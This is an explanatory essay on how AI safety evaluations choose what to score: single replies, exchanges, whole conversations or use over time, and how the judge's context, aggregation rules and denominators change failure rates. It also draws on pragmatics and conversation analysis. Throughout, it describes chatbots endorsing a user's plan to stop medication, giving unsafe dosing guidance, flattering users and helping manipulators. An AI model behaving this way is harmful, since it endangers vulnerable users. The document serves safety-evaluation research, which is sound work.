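# What unit of conversation AI safety evaluations should score

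## What a safety score is attached to

AI safety evaluations are tests that measure how often an AI system does something its testers count as harmful. Companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and academic researchers run their own. The published result is usually a percentage, such as the share of dangerous requests a chatbot helped with or the share of distressed users it answered poorly. That percentage depends on which unit the testers score. The unit can be a single message from the chatbot, that message together with the question it answers, a whole conversation, or all of one person's exchanges with the chatbot over several weeks. Researchers disagree about which unit to score, and the same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the choice.

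### From an input to a percentage

In the simplest evaluation, a tester sends the model an input, such as a request for help with a burglary, and records the reply. A judge then gives a verdict on the reply. After repeating this for a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, the tester reports the share of replies that failed. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works the same way. UK AISI's *Scoring* describes one step that turns the model's raw output into a score and another that combines the scores into summary figures. The judge need not be a person. UK AISI's options include a rule that picks an answer out of the text, a measure of similarity to a target answer, and a second language model that grades the reply. Acceptable answers to safety questions can usually be worded in many ways, so testers mostly use the second language model, known as an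 LLM judge.

Some judges choose between "safe" and "unsafe", while others give a mark out of ten or tick off a list of requirements. A chatbot can fail by saying too little as well as too much. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts a violation both when a system releases prohibited content and when it withholds permitted content (over-refusal). A bare refusal is close to the worst reply to a user in a suicidal crisis. For this reason, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had clinicians write out what a good reply to each of 718 such conversations would contain, and scored models on how much of it they delivered.

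NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and a single reported rate can refer to either. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. In that notice, NIST asked the public to comment on draft guidance by the end of March 2026.

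### Reply, exchange, conversation, use over time

A *reply* is one message from the AI system, which linguists would call an utterance. An *exchange* is a user's message together with the reply to it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) and many other papers call this a turn, but some use "turn" for the reply alone, so "per-turn" figures from two papers may measure different units. A *conversation* is all the exchanges of one session, in order. NIST's glossary is similar, defining a session as one tester paired with one application and a dialogue as the set of prompts and responses in that session. A person's *use over time* is all of that person's conversations with the system, across days or weeks. Most evaluations don't cover use over time because their simulated users exist for only one conversation.

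An invented conversation shows how much these distinctions matter. Over six exchanges, a user reports sleeping less, feeling sharper, and planning to stop a prescribed medicine. The chatbot's sixth reply is "Yes, that makes sense." A judge who sees the conversation up to each reply scores that reply for harm from 1 to 10, giving 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. A score of 7 or more counts as a failure.

The average mark is 3.2, which is comfortably safe, but the worst is 8. One reply in six fails, so the conversation fails if one failing reply is enough.

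The pattern has a clinical basis. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model play users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities. Their mania profile combines raised confidence and urgency with a reduced need for sleep. They also used a score of 7 out of 10 to locate the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation.

### Four choices behind one number

Anyone who turns that conversation into a published figure makes four decisions, often without listing them. They decide what the judge reads (the judge's context), which part of the conversation to score (the scored unit), how to combine several scores into one (the aggregation rule), and what the failure rate is a share of (the denominator).

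If the judge receives only the sixth reply, "Yes, that makes sense" is a harmless remark and gets a 1. The marks are now 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, and the conversation passes. The scored unit is the same four words in both cases, but the context given to the judge has changed.

In Inspect, this is a software setting. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the standard grader receives only the original input and the final answer unless the tester turns on an option to include the full chat history. If the original input was the user's opening remark about short nights, a grader on the default setting would read that remark and the answer "Yes, that makes sense", but nothing about the medicine.

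Some researchers deliberately withhold the conversation history from the judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave their exchange-level judge one exchange at a time, so that a rise in scores would reflect what the chatbot had just done. They accept that these scores cannot capture how earlier talk changes the meaning of a later reply, and a separate judge read whole conversations. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) defends the same decision on the ground that a judge that has read the earlier replies will carry an impression of them into the next score. That worry is reasonable, but the judge in that study still had context, because it received a description of the scenario, including its expected outcome, in place of the history. It therefore had information about the user that the chatbot may not have had.

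*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) scored each reply separately but showed the judge the preceding conversation. Its simulated patients announce in the first message that they intend to treat a serious condition themselves, then ask follow-up questions that would look educational in isolation, such as what dose doctors usually prescribe. The judge was given the history because the patient's plan is what makes the dose dangerous. Without it, the judge probably could not have applied the paper's definition of harm.

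Context given to a judge may not affect its verdict. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they could learn from new information but were broadly unlikely to revise a verdict when the context contradicted their prior view. Knowing that a judge saw the full conversation therefore doesn't tell the reader how much of it affected the verdict.

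What to score is a separate decision from what the judges read. In *DistressBench*, the judges read the whole conversation but score only the final reply. Rein and colleagues reason that the user experiences the reply they receive, and that good advice in an abandoned earlier reply does not help them. This is open to challenge, since a user who got a crisis line number in the first exchange still has it in the third. The choice also affects their results. Among conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis but left out some specific help that the clinicians had asked for, 18% offered no route to human help in the final reply, but only 5.5% offered none anywhere in the conversation.

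At the other extreme, a single verdict covers the whole conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, labels each dialogue safe or unsafe as a whole, and compares dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns. Such a verdict can catch a problem that no single reply contains, but it doesn't show where the problem occurred, so *CompanionSafe* also has the judge identify the offending replies. Rein and colleagues had only whole-conversation labels for a set of 20 adversarial conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen of these conversations contained at least one violation, but the labels don't show where the model first went wrong.

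When the scored unit is smaller than the conversation, evaluators have to combine the scores to rate the whole conversation. *DynaEval* (2021), a study of how to measure the quality of dialogue systems that predates today's chatbots, compared the mean, sum, maximum and product of turn scores. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for scoring conversations, uses the lowest turn score by default, so one bad reply lowers the score of the whole dialogue. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) averages the turn scores and then applies a pass mark, and separately estimates how long a conversation lasts before its first failing reply. The results of applying the common rules to the invented conversation are below, including a third version in which the user asks again and a seventh reply, scored 1, withdraws the bad advice.

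| Rule | Judge has the history | Sixth reply judged alone | Seventh reply corrects the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.2, pass | 2.0, pass | 2.9, pass |
| Worst reply | 8, fail | 4, pass | 8, fail |
| Last reply | 8, fail | 1, pass | 1, pass |
| Share of replies that fail | 1 in 6 | 0 in 6 | 1 in 7 |

The average never fails this conversation, and six more replies of harmless small talk, each marked 1, would lower it to 2.1. The worst-reply rule has the opposite bias, because extra replies can only worsen the score. Long conversations therefore fail more often than short ones even if the chatbot is no worse in them. Whether a later correction should count depends on the harm. Jamil and Schmitt found that 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply returned to a safe one at the third, but they still counted all 495 as failures because the patient already had the usable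 medical guidance. That seems right for a drug dose, but less obviously right for a flattering remark that the chatbot takes back a minute later.

Testers often run the same input several times, so the score for each input may itself combine several results. Inspect averages these repeats by default, but UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* also lists the median, the maximum, and rules that require a minimum number of successes. Among the options, pass_at_k gives the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits coding problems, while pass_k gives the probability that all of them do. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference matters a lot for safety, because a chatbot that gives one safe answer in five attempts would look excellent on pass_at_k.

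The same failures can also give different correct rates, depending on the denominator. If 20 people hold 100 conversations of six exchanges each, and ten of those conversations contain one failing reply each, the failure rate is 1.7% of replies (10 in 600) or 10% of conversations. It is 50% of users if the failures affect ten different people, and 5% if all ten affect one heavy user.

The mix of cases in the denominator affects a safety score as much as the unit does. *HRGuard* (2026) tests chatbots on relationship manipulation, using simulated manipulators in half of the dialogues and victims in the other half. Chatbots seldom give harmful help to the victims, so the pooled harm rate is about half the rate among manipulators. A model that assisted 40% of the manipulators would have a pooled rate of about 20%. Conversation length has a similar effect. *UniDial-EvalKit* lets the user either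 pool all turns or average across dialogues. If one conversation has ten failures in 50 exchanges and another has none in two, pooling gives a failure rate of 19% and averaging gives 10%.

### How small chances add up

Reply-level and conversation-level rates are related, and under one strong assumption the relation is simple. Let *p* be the chance that a reply fails. The chance that it does not is 1 − *p*. If each reply is independent of the others, the chance that all *n* replies are fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so

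chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, this comes to about 10% for a conversation of 10 replies and 39% for one of 50. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that 99% of replies are safe even though about 39% of 50-reply conversations contain a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole user base. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula in which each query *i* has its own failure chance *p*ᵢ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is why small tests miss rare failures. If one query in 100,000 goes wrong, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding nothing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Its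 result of about 1 is the expected number of harmful outputs per day; the probability of at least one is 63%. The researchers also sampled replies to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer.

Independence is a reasonable assumption there, because every sample starts with no earlier replies. It is false inside a conversation, where the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long step-by-step tasks, the more errors the researchers planted in a model's history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that 18 models answering questions about videos dropped a wrong answer 61.5% of the time after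 stating it once, but only 23.5% of the time after repeating it over four or more turns. Part of that gap arises because harder questions produce longer runs of errors. Neither study concerns safety, but Weilnhammer and colleagues provide direct evidence. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale than in the unedited version, and the difference lasted through all five exchanges that they followed.

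When failures within a conversation are not independent, the true share of conversations containing a failure can differ greatly from the formula's result. Suppose every reply has a 50% chance of failing in one conversation out of 50, and no reply fails in the other 49. The average failure rate per reply is still 1%, but at most 2% of conversations contain a failure, compared with the 39% that the formula gives for 50 replies. Jamil and Schmitt's data show that the formula's result can be too high or too low. Across eight models, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. If these failures were independent, 87% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply. The actual share was 71.6%, because failures clustered in the same conversations (no doubt partly because some models and some scenarios are much worse than others). Applying the formula to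 three replies using only the first-reply rate would have given 60%, which is too low because the later replies were worse than the first.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn safety, gives two limits on a conversation's chance of failure that hold even when replies don't fail independently. First, the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate replies, so 50 replies at 1% each give at most 50%. Second, if the chance of failure, given no failure so far, never drops below some floor, then the formula with that floor as *p* gives a minimum. For Jamil and Schmitt's three replies, the sum is more than 100%, so it sets no useful maximum, and the only sure minimum is 63.0%, the failure rate of the second reply alone. Anywhere from 63% to 100% of the conversations could have failed at those reply rates, so a tester who wants the conversation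 rate has to count the conversations that failed.

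## What pragmatics says about judging one utterance

In the invented conversation about the medicine, "Yes, that makes sense" scored 8 when the judge had read the earlier exchanges and 1 when it had not. Pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people communicate, offers an explanation. Three philosophers, Paul Grice, J. L. Austin and David Lewis, argued in different ways that the words of an utterance alone do not determine what the speaker has conveyed or done. For safety evaluations, Grice's argument is a reason to show the judge more of the conversation. Lewis's supports that too, and is also some reason to score more of the conversation.

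### What a reply conveys without stating it

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagines two people talking about a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but the hearer may well conclude that the friend is the sort of person who would steal. Grice called content that a speaker conveys without saying it an *implicature*.

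Hearers can work out implicatures because they assume that speakers are cooperating. Under Grice's cooperative principle, each speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. Grice grouped the more specific maxims under four headings. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a reading on which it doesn't. For example, a driver beside a stationary car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so the passer-by implicates this.

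Grice gave a general pattern for this reasoning. Applied to the chatbot's sixth reply, it goes roughly like this:

1. The user has announced a plan to stop a prescribed medicine, and the chatbot has replied that "that" makes sense.
2. The user has no reason to think the chatbot has stopped cooperating, and by now part of the purpose of the conversation is to get a view on the plan.
3. An adviser who knew of a serious danger would have mentioned it, because the user obviously needs to know (Quantity). An adviser who had no idea whether the plan was safe should not have approved it (Quality).
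4. So the chatbot can be cooperating only if it takes the plan to be reasonably safe.
5. The chatbot has done nothing to stop the user from reaching this conclusion, so the reply conveys that stopping the medicine is reasonably safe.

A judge who checked the reply for false statements would find none, because the harm comes from what the chatbot left out. In a similar example from Grice, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil seeking a philosophy job and mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

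The third step is the weak point in the derivation. People also say "that makes sense" to mean "I can see why you feel that way", which expresses sympathy rather than approval. Grice accepted that the prison remark could have meant any of several things, and two careful judges could also disagree about this reply, even with the whole transcript. Earlier exchanges may help them decide between the readings. If the user had asked whether to stop, approval is the more likely reading.

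A speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding a clause. (Grice says this about implicatures that a form of words normally carries, but it seems to hold here too.) "Yes, that makes sense, but please talk to your doctor before you change anything" no longer implies that the plan is safe. A firm warning two exchanges earlier might have much the same effect, since the user would then have less reason to take the chatbot's silence as reassurance.

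Grice listed what a hearer relies on to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and both parties' knowledge that they share all of this. A judge who sees only a chatbot's reply, "Yes, that makes sense," has little beyond the conventional meaning of the words. The judge doesn't know what "that" refers to, and so can't tell what the chatbot said, let alone what it implied.

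The requirement that both parties share the information also limits what a judge should use. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, the judge read a description of the scenario that the chatbot may not have had. If the user's bipolar disorder appears only in that description, it can make the reply more dangerous, but on Grice's account it can't change what the reply conveyed. A judge with private information therefore measures something closer to the risk of the situation than to the quality of the chatbot's answer.

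An evaluator could accept everything Grice wrote and still score each reply separately, provided the judge had read what came before it. Grice wrote that conversations are not normally a series of disconnected remarks, and that their purpose can change as they go on. But he always analysed a particular utterance and treated the rest of the conversation as evidence about it.

### The act and its effect

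Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, starts with sentences such as "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*". Someone who says this in the right circumstances is naming a ship, not describing one. Austin came to think that ordinary statements are acts as well, and he distinguished three things a speaker does. The *locutionary* act is saying words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, advising or promising. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading or alarming someone. The illocutionary act can be unclear even when the locutionary act is clear. For example, a hearer may fully understand the sentence "It is going to charge" but not know whether the speaker is giving a warning.

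By saying "Yes, that makes sense", the chatbot at least agreed with the user. Whether it did more depends on its standing. Austin observed that approving may be an exercise of authority or merely a reaction, and he put permitting, sanctioning and advising among the acts by which people exercise power or influence. A psychiatrist who said these words to a patient would be sanctioning the plan, while a friend would usually just be reacting to it. A general-purpose chatbot has no authority over anyone's prescription, so "advising" is probably the best description, but a chatbot that a clinic provides for its patients is closer to the psychiatrist. The judge may need information about which kind of chatbot it is scoring, and the transcript may not contain it. Austin held that philosophers' task is to explain "the total speech act in the total speech situation". That situation includes who the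 speakers are and what position they hold, but he did not say how far back in time it extends.

Austin's distinction between act and effect matters more for the choice of unit. According to a sentence that his editor added from a listener's notes, a judge who hears what someone said should be able to decide which illocutionary act the person performed, but not which effects it achieved. Similarly, an LLM judge reading a transcript can decide that the chatbot endorsed a dangerous plan to stop taking a medicine, but it can't tell whether the user then stopped. When a language model plays the user, no real person is taking the medicine. The failure rate from such a test measures how often the chatbot performs harmful acts. To estimate how many people come to harm, researchers have to find out what real users did afterwards.

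The boundary between an act and its effects is not completely sharp, because Austin thought that some effects belong to the act itself. A speaker has not warned an audience unless the audience hears the words and takes them as a warning, which Austin called *uptake*. A chatbot that puts its only caution in the ninth paragraph of a long answer may fail to warn the user. The user's next message is often the best evidence of uptake, so a judge who sees the conversation only up to the reply may credit the chatbot with a warning that the user never took in.

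Some acts also take two people. An offer of a bet generally becomes a bet only when somebody accepts it. Similarly, "Yes, that makes sense" has its force only as a response to what the user proposed. Conversation analysts study this kind of link as adjacency pairs. This is a modest argument for treating the exchange as the unit. However, Austin counted the response invited by an order or a question as a second act, not as part of the first.

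### Keeping score of a conversation

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game. At any moment the game has a score, which for Lewis includes the runs, the inning, and the numbers of strikes, balls and outs, and this score determines which plays are correct. A conversation's score includes, among other things, what the parties take for granted, which objects are most prominent, how precisely they are speaking, and any plan they are making together. Each contribution changes the score. The new score depends on the old one and on how the conversation has gone since, though Lewis allows that the rules may only narrow it down to a set of possible scores.

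In conversation, unlike baseball, the score tends to adjust so that whatever someone has just said becomes acceptable. Lewis called this *accommodation*. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and walking does not change the count to four. But in one of Lewis's examples of conversation, two people are planning to steal plutonium, and one says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." Even if the plan did not include a getaway car before, it does now, unless the other person objects.

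The objection clause makes the theory useful for judging chatbots, which often do harm by going along with the user. When the user says they plan to stop the medicine and the chatbot says this makes sense, both then take stopping for granted. The user can now ask whether to stop at once or gradually, which presupposes the decision to stop. To object at this point, the chatbot has to reopen that decision.

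The same thing can happen without any approval. Suppose the user's third message had been "Now that I'm well again, how should I use all this energy?" and the chatbot had offered tips on planning the day. Nobody would fault those tips, but by leaving "I'm well again" unchallenged, the chatbot has let it into the conversational score, and the plan to stop the medicine then looks like a natural consequence.

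McGowan's *Conversational Exercitives* (2004) builds on Austin and Lewis. Austin calls an act that grants or removes rights and privileges an *exercitive*. When a college president announces that students may not play loud music after 11 p.m., the announcement changes the rules, but a student who says the same words changes nothing because the student lacks the authority. McGowan argues that everyday remarks also change what is permissible, since any remark that triggers accommodation changes the score, and the score determines what counts as a proper next move. This can happen without the speaker intending it or the hearer noticing. For example, if someone mentions their children early in a conversation and nobody questions it, asking later whether they have any becomes odd.

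This example shows a change in which remarks are proper in the conversation. The argument needs another step to reach the separate question of whether it is all right to stop a medicine. Part of that step comes from one of Lewis's own cases, in which two people are both willing, perhaps out of deference, for one to control the other within certain limits. Within those limits, when the person in control says that something is permissible, it becomes permissible. A user who has come to rely on a chatbot for medical decisions has given it a little of that power, unlike a user who asks out of curiosity.

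McGowan goes further in her 2019 book *Just Words*, which argues that ordinary speech can enact harmful norms and so constitute harm, not merely cause it. Her main cases are racist and sexist remarks. Some critics reply that listeners can dismiss, contradict or ignore a remark, so it doesn't change a norm unless somebody takes it up. Others think such remarks express the speaker's view of the norms without changing them. A third response is to accept much of her framework but hold that bigoted remarks make harmful conduct permitted, and even preferred, without prescribing it. That description fits the medicine case fairly well, because the chatbot never told the user to stop. The first objection is serious, but it is weaker when the user came for reassurance and has just received it.

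Lewis and McGowan give more support to a larger unit than Grice does. If harm can build up in the conversational score, a series of replies may lead to a dangerous position although each reply changes very little. The invented conversation's marks of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 before its final 8 could describe such a drift. An evaluator could still mark each reply by how it changed the conversational score, but small changes may all pass. To catch the drift, the judge would also have to assess the position the conversation had reached.

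A judge may also need to read the messages that come after a reply. In *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, Ball (2018) argues that Lewis's theory makes what a speaker says depend partly on how the conversation goes afterwards. If the user answers "Great, I'll stop tonight" and the chatbot lets that pass, the case for reading its earlier reply as approval is stronger. If the chatbot instead answers "I meant that I can see why you want to, not that you should", the case for reading it as sympathy is stronger. On this view, a judge who stops at the reply is sometimes scoring it before its meaning is settled. Letting a chatbot explain away every bad answer one message later would be dangerous, particularly if the user has already acted on it, so an evaluator might use later messages to interpret the reply but not to excuse it.

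On whether a correction restores the earlier position, Lewis noticed that some changes to the conversational score are easier to make than to undo. Once a sceptic raises a previously ignored possibility of error, it tends to stay under consideration. If the same is true of medical risks, a chatbot's mention of relapse should have a fairly lasting effect, even if it comes as late as the seventh reply. Lewis supported the asymmetry only with examples and admitted that he didn't know why it exists.

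Lewis's theory is a reason to track the state of a conversation, but an evaluator can't calculate that state from the theory. Lewis thought the rules by which the score changes were probably seriously incomplete, and he declined to say exactly what the speakers' mental scoreboards are.

### When the speaker is a language model

Grice wrote about what speakers think and intend, and people disagree about whether language models do either. But two of the three conditions in his definition of implicature concern the hearer's reasoning. The hearer must be entitled to presume that the speaker is cooperating, and must need to suppose that the speaker believes the unstated content in order to keep that presumption. Only the third condition, that the speaker thinks the hearer can work this out, is directly about the speaker's mind. A user can go through all five steps of the medicine derivation whether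 or not the chatbot has beliefs. For safety purposes, it seems enough to ask what a reasonable user would infer, and to leave open whether the chatbot implied it.

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) applies Grice's maxims and speech act theory to chatbots. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer readings that don't attribute intentions, and they remain agnostic about whether AI systems could have minds. In one of their examples, a user upset by political news asks what to do, and the chatbot suggests doing whatever makes the user feel better. Taken literally, this includes bullying a colleague, and only context limits it to reasonable activities such as talking to a friend.

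They also argue that different kinds of utterance need different tests. An assertion should correspond to the facts. Advice should rest on a correct understanding of means and ends, and serve a goal that the listener has reason to pursue. A promise depends on whether the speaker keeps it, which is a problem for a system without lasting memory. They advise against most declarations that would need authority, and are wary of expressions of feeling, though they accept "I'm sorry to hear that" from a therapy chatbot if it helps the patient and the nature of the interaction is clear. The category matters when judging a reply such as "Yes, that makes sense", which may well be true as an assertion that the user's reasoning is understandable, but is bad advice to someone who is sleeping less and about to stop a medicine. A judge scoring factual accuracy would probably pass the reply, even after reading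 the full transcript.

The other theories assume less about the speaker's mental states. For Austin, a person who promises without intending to keep the promise has still promised. In McGowan's account, an utterance can change what is permissible without the speaker intending it to. Lewis assumed that the parties have mental representations of some kind, but he identified them only by their role in keeping score.

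Responsibility is harder to apply to chatbots. According to *Scorekeeping* (2018), a speaker who asserts something proposes to add information to what the parties take for granted and also takes on a commitment. A chatbot's reply can add to what a user takes for granted just as a person's can, but it is less clear who takes on the commitment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that existing chatbots are not moral agents who can bear responsibility for what they say. A safety score can avoid this difficulty if it measures the reply's effect on the user and doesn't assign blame.

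### Whether models can draw these inferences

Giving an LLM judge the whole conversation helps only if the judge can work out what the reply conveys in that context. In *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) survey datasets that test this ability, covering implicature, presupposition, speech acts and related topics. In many of these datasets, the model must choose the right interpretation from a list. Ma, Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have still not adequately evaluated the pragmatic competence of language models.

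*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests nearly the same skill that a context-reading judge needs. It keeps a question's wording fixed and varies the situation. In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model has to choose among five interpretations, and the right one is "Please close the window." The wrong answers are mostly meanings the same question could have in other situations, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the answer.

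On 400 difficult items, people chose the agreed interpretation 88% of the time on average, and the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, chose it 67% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives other figures, 76% for GPT-4o and 89% for people.) People did better, but the way the items were selected probably widened the gap. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which favors a high human score, and they chose the difficult items partly because models and annotators had agreed less on them. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82%, although it had also helped to write the items. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

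The kinds of error are more informative for safety testing than the totals. Arai and Ren report that earlier benchmarks found models too literal, but in their own test the models often read too much into the context. When an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people hear an offer of help, but one model interpreted it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models also inferred an apology from a single detail, such as a sheepish expression. When a model is the judge, these two kinds of error change the failure rate in opposite directions. An overly literal judge would miss the approval in "Yes, that makes sense", while one that reads too much into the context might find approval in a reply that only expressed sympathy.

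Instructions helped the smaller models a great deal but helped larger models little or not at all. GPT-5-nano improved from 41% to as much as 73% on the full set when prompted to interpret charitably, avoid unsupported conclusions or reason through the speaker's intent. A tester who uses a small model as a judge to save money should therefore expect the wording of the judge's instructions to affect the results.

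*DRInQ* is still an easier task in one respect than judging a long conversation, because its context is a short description of the scene that contains what the reader needs. A safety judge may have to find one relevant remark about sleep among forty exchanges. The same method would still work for testing safety judges. A tester could put "Yes, that makes sense" after a plan to stop a medicine and after a plan to take up running, and check whether the judge's score changes.

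## What conversation analysis says about judging an exchange

Conversation analysis is a field of sociology that studies recordings of ordinary talk to find out how people organise it. In *Conversation Analysis* (1990), Goodwin and Heritage credit Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson with developing it in the 1960s. In their early work, Sacks studied recorded calls to a suicide hotline and Schegloff studied calls to the police, according to Schegloff's *What Next?*. Analysts usually start from something they notice in a recording rather than from a hypothesis, as Clift and Mandelbaum explain in *Discovering a Candidate Phenomenon*.

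Austin treated a question and its answer as two separate acts, while conversation analysts study the link between them. Their findings support judging a reply together with what it responds to, but the pairs they describe often don't match the user message and reply that evaluators call an exchange.

### Turns and pairs

In conversation analysis, a turn is one speaker's stretch of talk, so a chatbot's reply is one turn and an exchange contains two. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes how people build turns and decide who speaks next. A turn consists of one or more units, each of which may be a sentence, clause, phrase or single word such as "yes". The speaker may change at the end of a unit, and listeners can usually predict roughly where that will be. If the current speaker has chosen someone, for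 example by asking them a question, that person should speak next. If not, anyone may start, and the first to do so gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue, and the same options apply at the end of the next unit.

In ordinary conversation, the length of a turn depends on the listeners as well as the speaker. In a debate, the order of turns is fixed beforehand. Sacks and colleagues observe that turns get longer as an event becomes more like a debate. Typed conversation with a chatbot is closer to a debate, because the two parties alternate and the user normally reads the whole reply before responding. If a friend said "Yes, that makes sense" and kept talking, the listener might interrupt with "Wait, so you think it's safe?" A chatbot that starts with the same words can go on to add a warning and an offer of further help, and a single verdict on the reply has to cover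 all of it.

Some turns come in *adjacency pairs*, in which one speaker's action leads people to expect a particular kind of response from another speaker. A question calls for an answer, a complaint for an apology or a denial, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. If the expected response doesn't come, people notice and look for a reason.

An evaluator's exchange always starts with the user, so it keeps together the pairs that the user starts but splits those that the chatbot starts. In a mental health evaluation, the most important pair in the transcript may be a chatbot asking, "Have you thought about hurting yourself?" and the user answering, "Sometimes." The question ends one exchange and the answer begins the next, so a judge who reads one exchange at a time, like the exchange-level judge used by Weilnhammer and colleagues, never sees them together.

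### How people refuse

People usually accept an invitation briefly and at once, but when they decline, they tend to pause, say "well" and give an excuse. Analysts call the quick acceptance a *preferred* response and the hedged refusal a *dispreferred* one. The terms refer to the form of the response, not to what anyone wants. According to Schegloff and Lerner's *Beginning to Respond* (2009), "well" at the start of an answer to a question such as "where?" or "why?" alerts the listener that the answer won't be straightforward. When Rathcke, Kapogianni and Page asked listeners to judge laughs that came after different delays, the listeners rated the late ones as less genuine and more sarcastic.

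This helps with the ambiguity in "Yes, that makes sense", which could express sympathy or approval. A person who sympathised with the user but doubted the plan would normally signal that doubt, perhaps with a "well" or a "but". The reply contains neither, so the user has some reason to take it as plain agreement. Users also have to rely on the wording in typed chat because a delay may only mean that the server is busy.

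Declining a request with an excuse can also leave the request open. Schegloff's 2007 book *Sequence Organization in Interaction* analyses speakers who keep making an offer to someone who doesn't want to accept it. Chatbot users can do the same with requests. If a chatbot declines to discuss a dose because it doesn't know the user's weight, the user can supply the weight and ask again. If the chatbot then answers, an evaluator who scores each reply records one pass and one failure, although the user got the dose information and learned from the first reply what to supply to get it.

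### Repair and longer sequences

Conversation analysts use the term *repair* for how people deal with problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. Most repair happens within the turn that contains the problem, and other people normally wait until that turn ends before raising the problem. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) found in *The Preference for Self-Correction* that speakers repair their own talk much more often than others repair it.

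Repair can separate the two halves of a pair by several turns. *Conversation Analysis*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as Goodwin and Heritage's review, includes a transcript of seven seconds of a Dutch telephone call. Jan asks his brother Ton, who is at a shipping exchange, whether their mother is there too. Ton says "huh?" and Jan repeats "mama". Ton asks "where", Jan asks "is she there?", and Ton asks "here?" Then Jan says "yes" just as Ton says "no!", and Jan quietly says "oh". Ton's "no!", the eighth turn, answers the question Jan asked in the first. A judge who saw only "yes" followed by "no!" would think the brothers were arguing.

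Conversation analysts treat a question, its answer, and any pairs the speakers insert between them as one *sequence*, with the question and answer as its base pair. A pair can also come before the base pair, as when someone asks "Are you busy tonight?" before making an invitation. The sequence is therefore another candidate for the scored unit, usually longer than an exchange and shorter than a conversation. Scoring by sequence would suit chatbots that ask clarifying questions before they answer. If a user asks about stopping a medicine and the chatbot first asks which medicine it is, a judge scoring only that reply may mark it down for containing no advice or warning, even though both may come in the next exchange.

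### The next turn as evidence

When someone answers a question, the answer shows that they took the previous turn to be a question. Sacks and colleagues call this a "proof procedure". Analysts can check their own reading of a turn against the response, which shows how the other participant understood it. The original speaker also sees the response and can correct a misunderstanding.

The next turn shows how the hearer understood the speaker, but the hearer may have misunderstood. *Presequences and Indirection* (Schegloff, 1988) gives the example of a mother who asks her son whether he knows who is going to a meeting. He thinks she is about to tell him, so he asks "Who?" He tells her who will probably be there only after she says she doesn't know. Schegloff argues that speech act theory, which grew out of Austin's work, considers the wrong range of meanings for such questions because it neglects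 their place in the talk.

A user's response such as "Great, I'll stop tonight" shows how that user understood the chatbot's answer, but it is weaker evidence of how a typical user would have understood it. If a tester wrote all the user's messages in advance, the next message is not evidence of how anyone understood the answer. If a language model plays the user and responds freely, its message shows how that model interpreted the answer, or perhaps only that it was following its instructions.

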